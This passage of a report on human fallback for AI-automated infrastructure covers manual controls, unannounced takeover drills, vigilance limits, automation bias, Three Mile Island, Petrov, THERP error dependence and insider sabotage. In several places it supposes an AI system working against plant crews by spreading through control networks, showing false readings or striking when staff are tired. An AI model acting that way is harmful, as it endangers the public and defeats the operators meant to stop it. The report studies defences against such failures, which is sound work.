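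Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, gave a different account in 2023. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) quotes him calling it a "non-event", probably caused by the employee who had been praised for catching it. The television station WTSP also reported his claim that the employee corrected the error within two minutes. Braithwaite said the FBI had concluded that there was no attack. The FBI was more cautious, telling CyberScoop that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The sheriff's office told WTSP that its investigation was still open.

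In both accounts, a person on duty quickly reversed a dangerous setting. Only the first would show that an operator can stop an intruder, and it is now too doubtful to rely on. The operator may not have been the last safeguard. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports Braithwaite's statement that alarms for the water's pH, a measure of acidity, would have alerted staff in time even if nobody had seen the change. The dispute also shows why a plant needs logs that record whether a command came from the operator's desk or from a remote user.

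### What the crew needs

After the attack in Ukraine, CISA advised companies to have plans for running or shutting down safely, and to assume that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Under that assumption, the crew needs instruments, hand controls and practice of its own.

| Requirement | What it is for | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors with their own cables and displays | Noticing a problem that the main screens hide | Installation, calibration, and time spent on readings that disagree |
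| A wired shutdown | Stopping equipment when the control system refuses to | Installation, regular tests, and lost production when it trips by mistake |
| Valves and breakers that work by hand | Stopping or restarting equipment one piece at a time | Maintenance, and enough people to reach them |
| Paper procedures and drawings | Knowing the normal settings and the order of steps | Staff time to keep them up to date |
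| A separate voice link | Coordinating people at different places | Radios or dedicated phones, batteries and regular checks |
| A safe state that the plant can hold | Gaining time to find out what is wrong | Storage, cooling or backup power, often a construction project |

Paper and radios are cheap enough for almost any waterworks. Independent sensors are affordable if the owner installs them only for the few quantities that could cause grave harm. Hand valves are much cheaper to keep than to add to an existing plant, so owners should be slow to remove them when modernising a site. The Ukrainian companies had simply kept their manual controls, rather than buying them as a defence against hackers.

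A separate sensor needs its own path to the person who reads it. Many plants have two sensors on the same pipe but send both signals through one controller to one screen. This protects against a broken sensor but not against an intruder in the controller. A plain dial on the pipe is often enough if a floor operator reads it on every round and records the reading on paper.

The wired shutdown should cut power to the equipment, or release a valve that closes by spring or gravity, without relying on a computer. Its main drawback is that people will sometimes use it unnecessarily. If a mistaken shutdown loses a day's production and the manager blames the operator, the next operator will hesitate to use it. The owner should therefore decide in advance to treat mistaken shutdowns as an ordinary expense.

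Paper procedures need to include settings that the automation normally chooses. If an AI system has selected a pump's speed for three years, the old procedure may give a speed that no longer suits the plant. The crew also needs to know which remote connections to disconnect and in what order.

Voice links are easy to overlook because office phones usually work. SANS and E-ISAC recommend an alternative means of communication for essential services. A crew that closes breakers at several substations has to coordinate, since reconnecting too much demand at once could cause another outage. The crew should test its radios in the pump rooms and basements, where reception may be poor.

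How long a plant can hold its safe state determines how quickly everything else has to happen. A town that uses 10,000 cubic metres of water a day needs about 3,300 cubic metres in its reservoir to last eight hours with the pumps off, and 10,000 to last a full day. A bigger reservoir is expensive, but asking people to halve their use would extend eight hours to 16 at almost no cost.

### Plants that nobody can run by hand

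With hand controls, a crew can keep some facilities running but can only shut others down. A crew can often run a simple waterworks for days by setting the pumps and valves by hand, though this takes more people and may produce less water. A crew can do the same with a local distribution grid if the substations have manual controls.

People can disconnect solar farms and large batteries by hand, but they cannot replace the electronics that switch many times a second to convert direct current into alternating current. In a data centre, people can cut the power and perhaps keep the cooling running at a fixed speed, but the computing is automatic. Operators can shut down a large nuclear reactor by hand and keep it cool, but they would not try to produce electricity for a week without its control systems. A control room also could not manage a national grid with many thousands of small generators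 by phone, and the Iberian blackout showed that grid voltage can change too fast for manual switching.

A large chemical plant may have hundreds of automatic controllers that hold temperatures, pressures and flows steady, and no crew could do all of that work by hand. Separate safety systems close valves or stop equipment when pressure, temperature or gas readings pass a limit. AI usually adjusts the controllers' targets, though at a Japanese chemical plant an AI system from the engineering company Yokogawa directly controlled a distillation column for 35 days. A crew can therefore switch off the AI and continue with the ordinary controllers. If the crew cannot trust those either, it has to shut the plant down.

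An owner should write down which of these cases applies to each part of the site. Where nobody can run the equipment by hand, manual fallback means stopping it safely and keeping it stopped. Customers then need another supply in the meantime. Calling this "switching to manual" would wrongly suggest that the crew can keep the equipment running.

### Proving that people can take over

A manual fallback plan is unproven until a crew has carried it out. For a chemical plant, a demanding but reasonable test is to run one unit for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits for safety and quality. The crew should have the unit stable within 30 minutes of switching the AI off. Three days is long enough to involve several shifts, so the plant cannot pass by relying on a single veteran operator.

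Plant managers have to decide in advance when the AI should be switched off and who makes that decision. Good reasons to switch it off include corrupted data, erratic control actions, a reading close to a safety limit, and an operator judging that the AI's advice doesn't match conditions in the plant. The console operator should be able to switch it off without waiting for the AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off. Cybersecurity staff investigate, but they should not be able to veto an urgent safety decision.

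A plant can start cheaply with a discussion around a table. In one scenario, the AI running a distillation column begins to push production too hard while the security team reports suspicious activity. The participants talk through switching off the AI and running the column without it for the next 24 hours. They may find that the alarm list is much longer, that nobody remembers the normal settings, or that a junior operator has never run the column without the AI. People lose manual skills they do not use, so the plant should repeat the exercise with equipment and time it.

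After a real incident, the AI should return to service in stages. Engineers first find the cause and check the model and its data. The AI then makes recommendations for a trial period while people run the unit, and it regains control only if its advice has been sound.

The main weakness of this test is that it leaves the ordinary control system in place and assumes the system can be trusted. That is suitable for a failed AI product, but too easy as a test against an AI system that has spread through the control network. Owners should therefore run two kinds of drill, one with the automation gone and the screens blank, and one with the screens appearing to work normally but showing false readings. The crew will usually notice blank screens at once, so the first drill mostly tests whether it can run or stop the plant, while the second tests whether it notices the problem at all.

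### A drill with a pass mark

*SoK* recommends measuring the whole time from the start of unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, including the minutes people spend checking an alert and getting approval. An observer can record this in three parts:

Total time = time to notice + time to take control + time to reach a safe state

The time to notice runs until somebody says that the automation cannot be trusted, and the time to take control runs until the automation can no longer move the equipment. The plant counts as being in a safe state only when an independent reading confirms it.

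The waterworks example, an overdose of treatment chemical, would make a good drill. The crew has 120 minutes before the harm becomes irreversible. The owner sets the pass mark at 90 minutes, which leaves half an hour in case a real incident is harder to handle than the drill. The screens show normal dosing, but the crew tests a water sample by hand every hour, which takes five minutes.

The dosing really is normal, so nobody has to tamper with the plant. When the operator tests the next sample, the observer hands over a card showing a high reading. The operator must then decide whether to believe the card or the screen. The crew takes control by isolating the dosing pump at its local switch and closing the valve by hand. It reaches a safe state by keeping the affected water away from the town and testing another sample. The crew performs the physical steps on a standby dosing line, so the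 real treatment continues.

Here are invented results for five crews, in minutes.

| Crew | Notice | Take control | Reach a safe state | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 19 | 14 | 55 | Pass |
| B | 41 | 25 | 12 | 78 | Pass |
| C | 35 | 48 | 15 | 98 | Fail |
| D | 28 | 20 | 11 | 59 | Pass |
| E | 64 | 17 | 12 | 93 | Fail |

The average of about 77 minutes would pass, but every crew needs to pass because only one will be on duty in an emergency. Crew C lost half an hour because the supervisor phoned a manager for permission to stop the pump. Giving the supervisor written authority to stop it would prevent that delay. Crew E did nothing wrong, but the simulated fault began just after a sample, so nobody could have noticed it for an hour. Sampling every 30 minutes would cut the longest time to notice to 35 minutes, and crew E would then have finished in 64 minutes or less.

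The crew should not know the date of a drill. An observer who appears only on drill nights gives it away, so observers should also visit on ordinary nights. The organiser should keep the plan on paper, in case an AI assistant that can read calendars mentions it to the crew. A few people need to know the date, including someone who can stop the drill immediately with an agreed phrase if a real alarm sounds.

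Ten passes in a row cannot rule out a crew that would fail one time in four. If a crew fails each drill with probability p and the drills are independent, its chance of passing all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 0.26. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 passes in a row. Small plants will never reach that number with a single scenario, and should examine how crews spent their time during the drills at least as closely as how many they passed.

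Drills are cheap compared with employing the crew. At the labour cost assumed earlier, $140,000 for 1,700 hours, an hour of one person's time costs about $82. A four-hour drill with four crew members and two observers would cost just under $2,000. Testing five crews twice a year would cost about $20,000, less than 1% of the $2.94 million the owner spends to fill four posts. The 72-hour test costs much more, mainly because the plant may produce less during it.

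### Signs that staffing is only nominal

A fully staffed facility may still have nobody who could intervene. An inspector can find most of the following signs of this in one unannounced night visit by asking the people on duty to show how they would stop something.

- Every display on site gets its data from the same network.
- The operator has to phone someone before stopping equipment.
- The hand valve is stuck, or its key is in an office that is locked at night.
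- The emergency procedures exist only on the server, or describe equipment that the plant has since replaced.
- The radios have never worked in the pump room.
- Nobody on the shift has run or stopped the plant without its automation.
- The same floor operator has to be in two places at once under the emergency plan.
- The crew approves every AI recommendation, and the log contains no refusals.
- Staff restart equipment after unexplained stoppages and do not report them.
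- Managers announce drills in advance and keep no times.

Some of these faults take only an afternoon to fix. But until the owner has fixed the faults and the crew has passed a drill, planners should count the post as empty in any scenario where an intruder controls the network.

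## Human error: inattention, misplaced trust and lost skill

On an ordinary night shift, a crew mostly watches equipment that works. People do this badly even when they are well trained and motivated. They also come to trust a machine that is nearly always right, and they lose skills that the machine has made unnecessary. Better automation tends to make these problems worse, because the crew sees fewer faults and gets less practice. An owner therefore has to plan for qualified staff who are present but still miss a problem.

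### Half an hour of attention

In the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines missed more radar signals the longer they watched. They were extensively trained and had every reason to try hard, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface one step per second, and observers had to report each time it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, there were 12 skips in 20 minutes. Observers worked for either an hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

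Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Observers who took the break recovered completely. A phone call after an hour encouraging people to try harder also brought a sharp improvement, but warning them to be alert at particular moments did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the call as a useful interruption. Telling the night shift to pay attention will probably do little on its own.

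In later experiments, the decline in performance was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A plant operator may wait months for a serious fault, and people detect fewer signals when signals are rare. But a control room is more varied than a blank dial. In some experiments with between 6 and 36 sources to watch, performance hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. In another, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. Half an hour is therefore a sensible limit for watching one quiet screen, but only a rough guide for anything busier.

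Researchers still disagree about what declines. One measure, d′, describes how well a person can tell a fault from a normal reading:

d′ = z(share of faults reported) − z(share of normal readings reported as faults)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose that at the start of the night an operator reports 85% of faults and mistakenly reports 5% of normal readings as faults, which gives a d′ of 2.68. Two hours later, the shares are 70% and 1.7%, and d′ is 2.64. The operator can still tell faults from normal readings almost as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If false reports had stayed at 5%, d′ would have fallen to 2.17, which would indicate a loss of sensitivity.

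An owner can make operators less reluctant to report by not blaming them for false alarms, but operators who have lost sensitivity need a break or a clearer signal. Operators may also stop looking at the screen. That reduces both correct reports and false alarms, so it is hard to tell from the figures alone whether this or one of the other explanations is right.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours. Control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly between 11pm and 7am, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC concluded that managers either knew and condoned this or should have known.

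Stello (1988) reports in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that operators at times left the control room area unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to the job. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, an NRC official testified that three of the four reactor operators on a shift had once been dozing at the same time as their superintendent.

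The plant had officially filled its posts, but staff slept on duty, and extra people on the same shift might have slept too. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, calls the sleeping a deliberate practice that management tolerated. Limits on working hours would not have been enough to stop it.

The company replaced managers from shift level up to the chief executive, and about half of the new ones came from outside. It created a shift manager post to put more management in the control room at night, and began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. It also introduced a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The NRC allowed the plant to restart after two years. Because the company made so many changes at once, nobody can say which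 mattered most. In 2008 the NRC issued a finding against the plant's later owner over inattentive security guards, so reforming one group of staff does not necessarily prevent inattention in another.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that affects even operators who are wide awake. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave operators with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those tasks include supervising the automation and taking over when it fails.

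A computer is hard to supervise when its owner installed it because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account. The supervisor can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge called this kind of supervision "an impossible task". Where people must check the details, Bainbridge wanted the computer to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. An owner buying an AI system could demand the same, though this would exclude many of the most capable models.

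Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank starts to leak, a controller may open the inlet valve further to hold the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too big to manage. A display of how far the valve is open would reveal the fault much earlier.

An operator who takes over also needs time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching may have to gain that understanding during the emergency.

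Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a related limit for operators of power grids, railways and air traffic:

Last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs

Suppose a power line will overheat and disconnect at 14:30, and rerouting the electricity takes ten minutes, so the operator must decide by 14:20. If an AI assistant recommends a solution at 14:12, the operator has eight minutes, too little time to work out the state of the grid from scratch. The operator is formally a human in the loop, but may be able to do little more than accept the recommendation. An assistant that raised the problem at 13:50 would give the operator 30 minutes, enough time to make an independent decision.

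### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow its bad advice despite having evidence against it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not suspect trouble for more than 90 minutes because their alarm software gave no alerts.

Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated misplaced trust in a 2023 study in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

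Reading mammograms differs from running a waterworks, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. But they all had independent evidence in the image in front of them. This experiment suggests that many pump-room operators would agree with an AI system even if they had a separate gauge to check it against.

Trust of this kind is understandable. Suppose an AI system makes 50 recommendations per 12-hour shift and one in 10,000 is wrong. An operator who works 1,700 hours a year would see about 7,000 recommendations and, on average, less than one error. Checking them all at five minutes each would take almost 600 hours, which few managers would pay for and few people would keep doing properly.

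Telling people to distrust everything also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. It is more realistic to have people thoroughly check the few recommendations that could cause grave harm.

### Skills that fade

An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge warned that years of monitoring can make experienced operators perform like inexperienced ones, because they lose their sense of when and how strongly to act. They may not know whether a fault or their own corrections are making the plant swing. A crew might then wrongly conclude that manual fallback is failing and switch a compromised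 AI system back on.

Medicine provides one of the few measurements of what happens when experts get used to AI. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

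The study compared 1,443 patients but did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, so the doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully. The distinction matters less to a plant owner, because in either case the crew would perform worse on a night when the AI was off.

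Operators who don't practise lose knowledge as well as dexterity. People remember what they use often, and they can apply little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise it. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Many of those early operators have since retired. An owner should find out how many of the current crew have ever run the plant manually, because the crew's average years of service may be a poor guide to this.

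### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, automatic systems responded correctly to an emergency and operators reversed the response. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

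| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | The pumps stop, the reactor shuts down and the relief valve sticks open |
| 04:02 | Emergency pumps start automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute |
| About 04:05 | An operator stops one emergency pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 04:11 | An alarm indicates water at the bottom of the containment building |
| 05:14–05:41 | Operators turn off the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking violently |
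| 06:22 | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |
| 06:48 | As much as two-thirds of the core may be uncovered |
| About 07:20 | Operators restart full emergency cooling, but only for 18 minutes |

Steam was forming in the Three Mile Island reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators saw the level in the tank rising and believed the reactor had too much water. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water above the core. A light showed that the power holding the relief valve open was off, and the operators mistakenly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

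Other evidence pointed to a leak. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe indicated an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a small leak had kept the pipe at nearly 200°F for some time, so the crew had learned to disregard high readings. About 100 alarms also went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

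The core partially melted, but the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects. The NRC attributes the accident to a combination of equipment failures, poor design and workers' mistakes. The four men in the control room do not deserve all the blame, because their instruments and training misled them. Still, any owner who lets a crew override automation risks the crew overriding it when it is right. A slow confirmation step before turning off emergency cooling would reduce that risk, but a crew should seldom have to wait to shut down a pump to make it safe.

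Accounts differ on why someone finally closed the backup valve. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about it by phone. Edward Frederick, the other control room operator, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but he also said the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the engineer or the supervisor prompted the closure, the useful idea came from someone who had not spent two hours defending the original diagnosis.

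### When people were right

Early on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the computer reported one American missile and then four more. The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors, although he later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. The alarm was false because the satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

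Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alert. He expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and radar operators had seen nothing. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov also worked on the warning system's software and knew that the system was new and often unreliable. An operator supervising an AI system that has been right for three years may have similar independent evidence but be much less inclined to believe it.

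The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. At least three levels of command stood above his centre, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), and the alarm had gone up the chain of command automatically. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching missiles. At most, commanders would have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. Podvig therefore considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", though the Soviet leadership took the incident seriously enough to set up a high-level investigation.

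A less famous incident is better evidence about staff in general, because the outcome did not depend on one exceptional officer. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order. This is a good result for human judgement, but it also suggests that an operator of 30 similar sites should expect at least one crew to obey a plausible but false instruction.

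*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in how people work as a defect, when training, procedures and automation succeed only because people adapt them to circumstances. Petrov departed from his instructions, while the operators at Three Mile Island largely did what they had been trained to do. An owner who punishes every departure from procedure may prevent some mistakes but also deter the crew from using the judgement they were hired for.

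### Putting numbers on human error

Engineers who assess a plant's risks often need to estimate how likely the crew is to fail. In human reliability analysis, they break a job into steps and estimate the probability of an error at each one:

Probability of error = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities

If operators misread a gauge three times in 300 readings, the probability of error is 1% per reading. Analysts take such figures from records, simulator trials or expert judgement, and adjust them for conditions such as stress, poor displays or lack of time. They then combine the probabilities for each step to estimate how often the whole job will go wrong.

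The combination is difficult because one person's error can make another person's error more likely. An influential method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), accounts for this with five levels of dependence. The NRC's handbook for the method has a chapter on dependence. Suppose an operator sets a valve wrongly 1 time in 100, and the colleague who checks it has the same probability of error when working alone (N = 0.01).

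| Dependence | Chance that the checker errs after the operator has erred | With N = 0.01 | Both err, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% | About 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% | About 15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | About 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

A fully independent checker catches 99 of every 100 errors, while a highly dependent one catches only about half. Adding a third person who depended just as heavily on the second would still leave about 25 joint failures in 10,000, more than two people with moderate dependence would. Choosing a better checker helps little. With moderate dependence, a checker who erred only 1 time in 1,000 when working alone would still leave about 14 joint failures in 10,000.

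Two people who read the same screen will both be misled if it is wrong. People with the same training may misinterpret a correct reading in the same way, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the pressurizer level. A junior operator may see the problem but defer to a senior colleague who has already said the valve is closed. All three conditions apply in many control rooms, so it would be optimistic to assume that a routine second signature has low dependence on the first.

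The staff at Peach Bottom worked the same dull hours of the night under managers who tolerated sleeping, so one person's sleep made another's more likely. Assuming that they slept independently would badly understate the risk of everyone being asleep at once. If each of four people independently slept for 5% of a shift, all four would be asleep together about six millionths of the time, or a little over three minutes a year in a control room staffed at all hours.

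These estimates have other weaknesses. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* questions how the method's values were set and proposes revising them with experimental results. The analyst also has to judge which level of dependence applies, and in the valve example that choice changes the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 100 in 10,000. Some analysts set a minimum probability for joint failure, because long chains of supposedly independent checks can produce implausibly small numbers. In a newer NRC model, the analyst assesses how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next, which is more informative than a label such as "moderate".

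Error rates are also a poor guide to how a crew will perform when an AI system is working against it, since the system could wait until the crew was tired or busy. These rates are more useful for comparing two ways of organising a check than for predicting how often a crew will fail.

### What helps

Breaks and rotation have the best experimental support. Besides Mackworth's result, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and slow responses. Two qualified people could swap roles every half-hour, with one watching the main screen while the other does rounds or tests equipment. A lone operator can't rotate, but regular calls like those at Drax would at least interrupt the watch. These experiments lasted only hours, so they can't show whether the benefit persists over months of night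 shifts.

Active work helps if it requires thought. Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are, so an hourly log is weak protection. Taking a water sample and predicting the result before reading it would be better. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where manual control is impractical. In several experiments, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals became rare. This supports simulator sessions with many faults, in addition to the drills. Making the real automation fail on purpose would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it.

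The evidence for reducing alarms is less direct. In one experiment, 48 men watched simulated air traffic displays for two hours. Those with 16 targets responded more slowly than those with 4 or 8, and only they slowed further over time. Targets are not alarms, but the result fits the experience at Three Mile Island. Engineers can start by removing alarms that require no action and grouping those with a single cause. They should use fixed rules that the crew can read, rather than let an AI system choose.

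The most direct way to reduce dependence is to have two people diagnose the problem separately. The second person reads a different instrument and writes down a conclusion before hearing the first person's, and the junior of the two speaks first. If this reduced dependence from high to low, joint failures would fall from about 50 in 10,000 to about 6, according to THERP's equations. The real improvement could be smaller, but the procedure takes only a few minutes. In a long emergency, the crew can also phone someone outside the control room, give them the raw readings without the crew's explanation, and ask what they think is happening.

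## Insiders: when a member of staff is the threat

An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it to cause harm, whether willingly, under pressure or after being deceived. A crew that can stop a misbehaving AI system has keys, passwords and hand controls, and it knows which alarms people tend to ignore. A colleague who checks a valve is a safeguard only if they want it set correctly. Each additional employee can therefore check the others' work, but also has access that could be misused.

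### Eighty people with access

The four posts in the earlier example take about 25 people. With guards, maintenance staff and contractors, perhaps 80 people can get at something dangerous. Suppose each has a chance p of 1 in 1,000 per year of turning against the facility, independently of the others. For n people:

Chance that at least one turns = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Chance that at least two turn = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

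| People with access | At least one turns | At least two turn | A given pair both turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.03% | 1 in a million |
| 80 | 7.7% | 0.3% | 1 in a million |
| 160 | 14.8% | 1.1% | 1 in a million |

Increasing the staff from 80 to 160 nearly doubles the chance of having one insider and nearly quadruples the chance of having two. The risk from any given pair doesn't change. More staff are therefore a danger mainly where one person acting alone can do serious harm, and the owner can hire more freely where a dangerous step takes two people. The owner can also reduce the risk without dismissing anyone by giving only 25 of the 80 access to the most dangerous equipment.

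The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the true risk surely varies by person and by year. But even a small yearly risk adds up. At that rate, if everyone who leaves is replaced, the chance that at least one member of the 80-person staff becomes a threat over 20 years is about 80%.

The figure for pairs depends heavily on the assumption that employees turn independently of each other. If an employee whose partner had turned had a 10% chance of turning too, the risk for that pair would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Two insiders may also arrange to work together. Eighty people form 3,160 possible pairs, and if staff can choose their partners, two insiders can choose each other. Random pairing only partly prevents this. It would put the two together on only 1 shift in 79, but after about 55 shifts they would have an even chance of having worked together at least once, and a full-time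 employee works far more 12-hour shifts than that in a year.

### Whether more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, American nuclear facilities came under pressure to hire more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more could make the facilities less secure. Every added guard might be the one who lets attackers in, just as every engine added to an aircraft provides a backup but could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Guards may also relax because they expect their colleagues to respond, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

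Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also be the remedy. A small one may not have enough people for a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together to take a dangerous step. One traitor could be decisive among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. Bunn also showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how shirking is modelled. In Sagan's model, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness never reaches zero. No public data showed which model was closer to the truth.

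Both could be right, depending on how fast a facility hires. Bunn expected a facility in a hurry to shorten background checks and training, or to make its existing guards work longer hours. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a government that keeps adding guards while its capacity to supervise them stays the same. In the simulation, security improved at first, then declined before it reached the target. The model assumes, reasonably, that stretched supervision makes infiltration easier, so it can't prove that this happens. An owner who adds a night crew should also budget for more supervisors and vetting staff.

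### The oil valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, the steam turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, lost its lubricating oil and the reactor shut down automatically. Somebody had opened by hand a valve meant to drain the oil into an emergency tank if a fire broke out. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur had also turned round the valve's position sign so that it still read "closed". The turbine could not stop in time, and its shaft seized.

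The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Early reports put the repair cost at €30 million. BRF puts the repair and lost production together at nearly €140 million, which fits Bunn's later range of $100 million to $200 million. The operator, Electrabel, says in *Doel 4* that 600 people worked on the turbine and that the plant restarted on 19 December.

The criminal inquiry lasted seven years without identifying a culprit, and the investigating magistrate charged nobody. Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had done it, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. There was no camera near the valve, and the plant's badge system did not closely match access to each person's job, so there were too many possible suspects to narrow down.

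The motive is also unknown. Investigators considered terrorism, and Insurance Journal (2016) reports they found that a former Doel employee had died fighting abroad earlier in 2014. Nobody has shown a connection, no group claimed responsibility, and an employee with a grudge is just as possible.

Doel complicates the case for hand controls as a defence against AI. The valve was one of these controls, since no software could have stopped a person from opening it. Removing it would have made an oil fire more dangerous, and locking it could delay someone responding to a fire. One compromise is to leave the valve unlocked but fit it with a switch, wired directly to an alarm in the control room, that alerts staff whenever someone opens it. With that warning, a floor operator might have been able to close the valve, since the tank took more than half an hour to empty.

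In December 2014, Belgium's regulator imposed more cameras, tighter access controls and a rule that nobody may be alone in specified areas, according to a Harvard report that PBS quotes.

### Germanwings and the locked door

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend. He kept the door locked and did not respond to controllers, the cabin phone or knocking, according to the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out, so the captain could not get back in. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

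The BEA did not recommend changing the doors. According to FlightGlobal, it considered an attack from outside the cockpit the greater risk. Euronews (2016) reports that the BEA also thought it impossible to design a system that stops threats from both sides. The BEA's recommendations focused on pilots' mental health. According to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*, the co-pilot hid his illness for fear of losing his licence, and private doctors who knew how ill he was did not inform the authorities, partly because the rules on confidentiality were unclear.

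The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded faster than the investigators, and has since changed its position twice.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | EASA recommends at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or equivalent measures |
| July 2016 | EASA lets airlines decide after assessing their own risks |
| April 2017 | German airlines drop the two-person requirement |
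| July 2018 | Australia's regulator, CASA, leaves the choice to airlines |
| May 2026 | EASA again recommends two people at all times |

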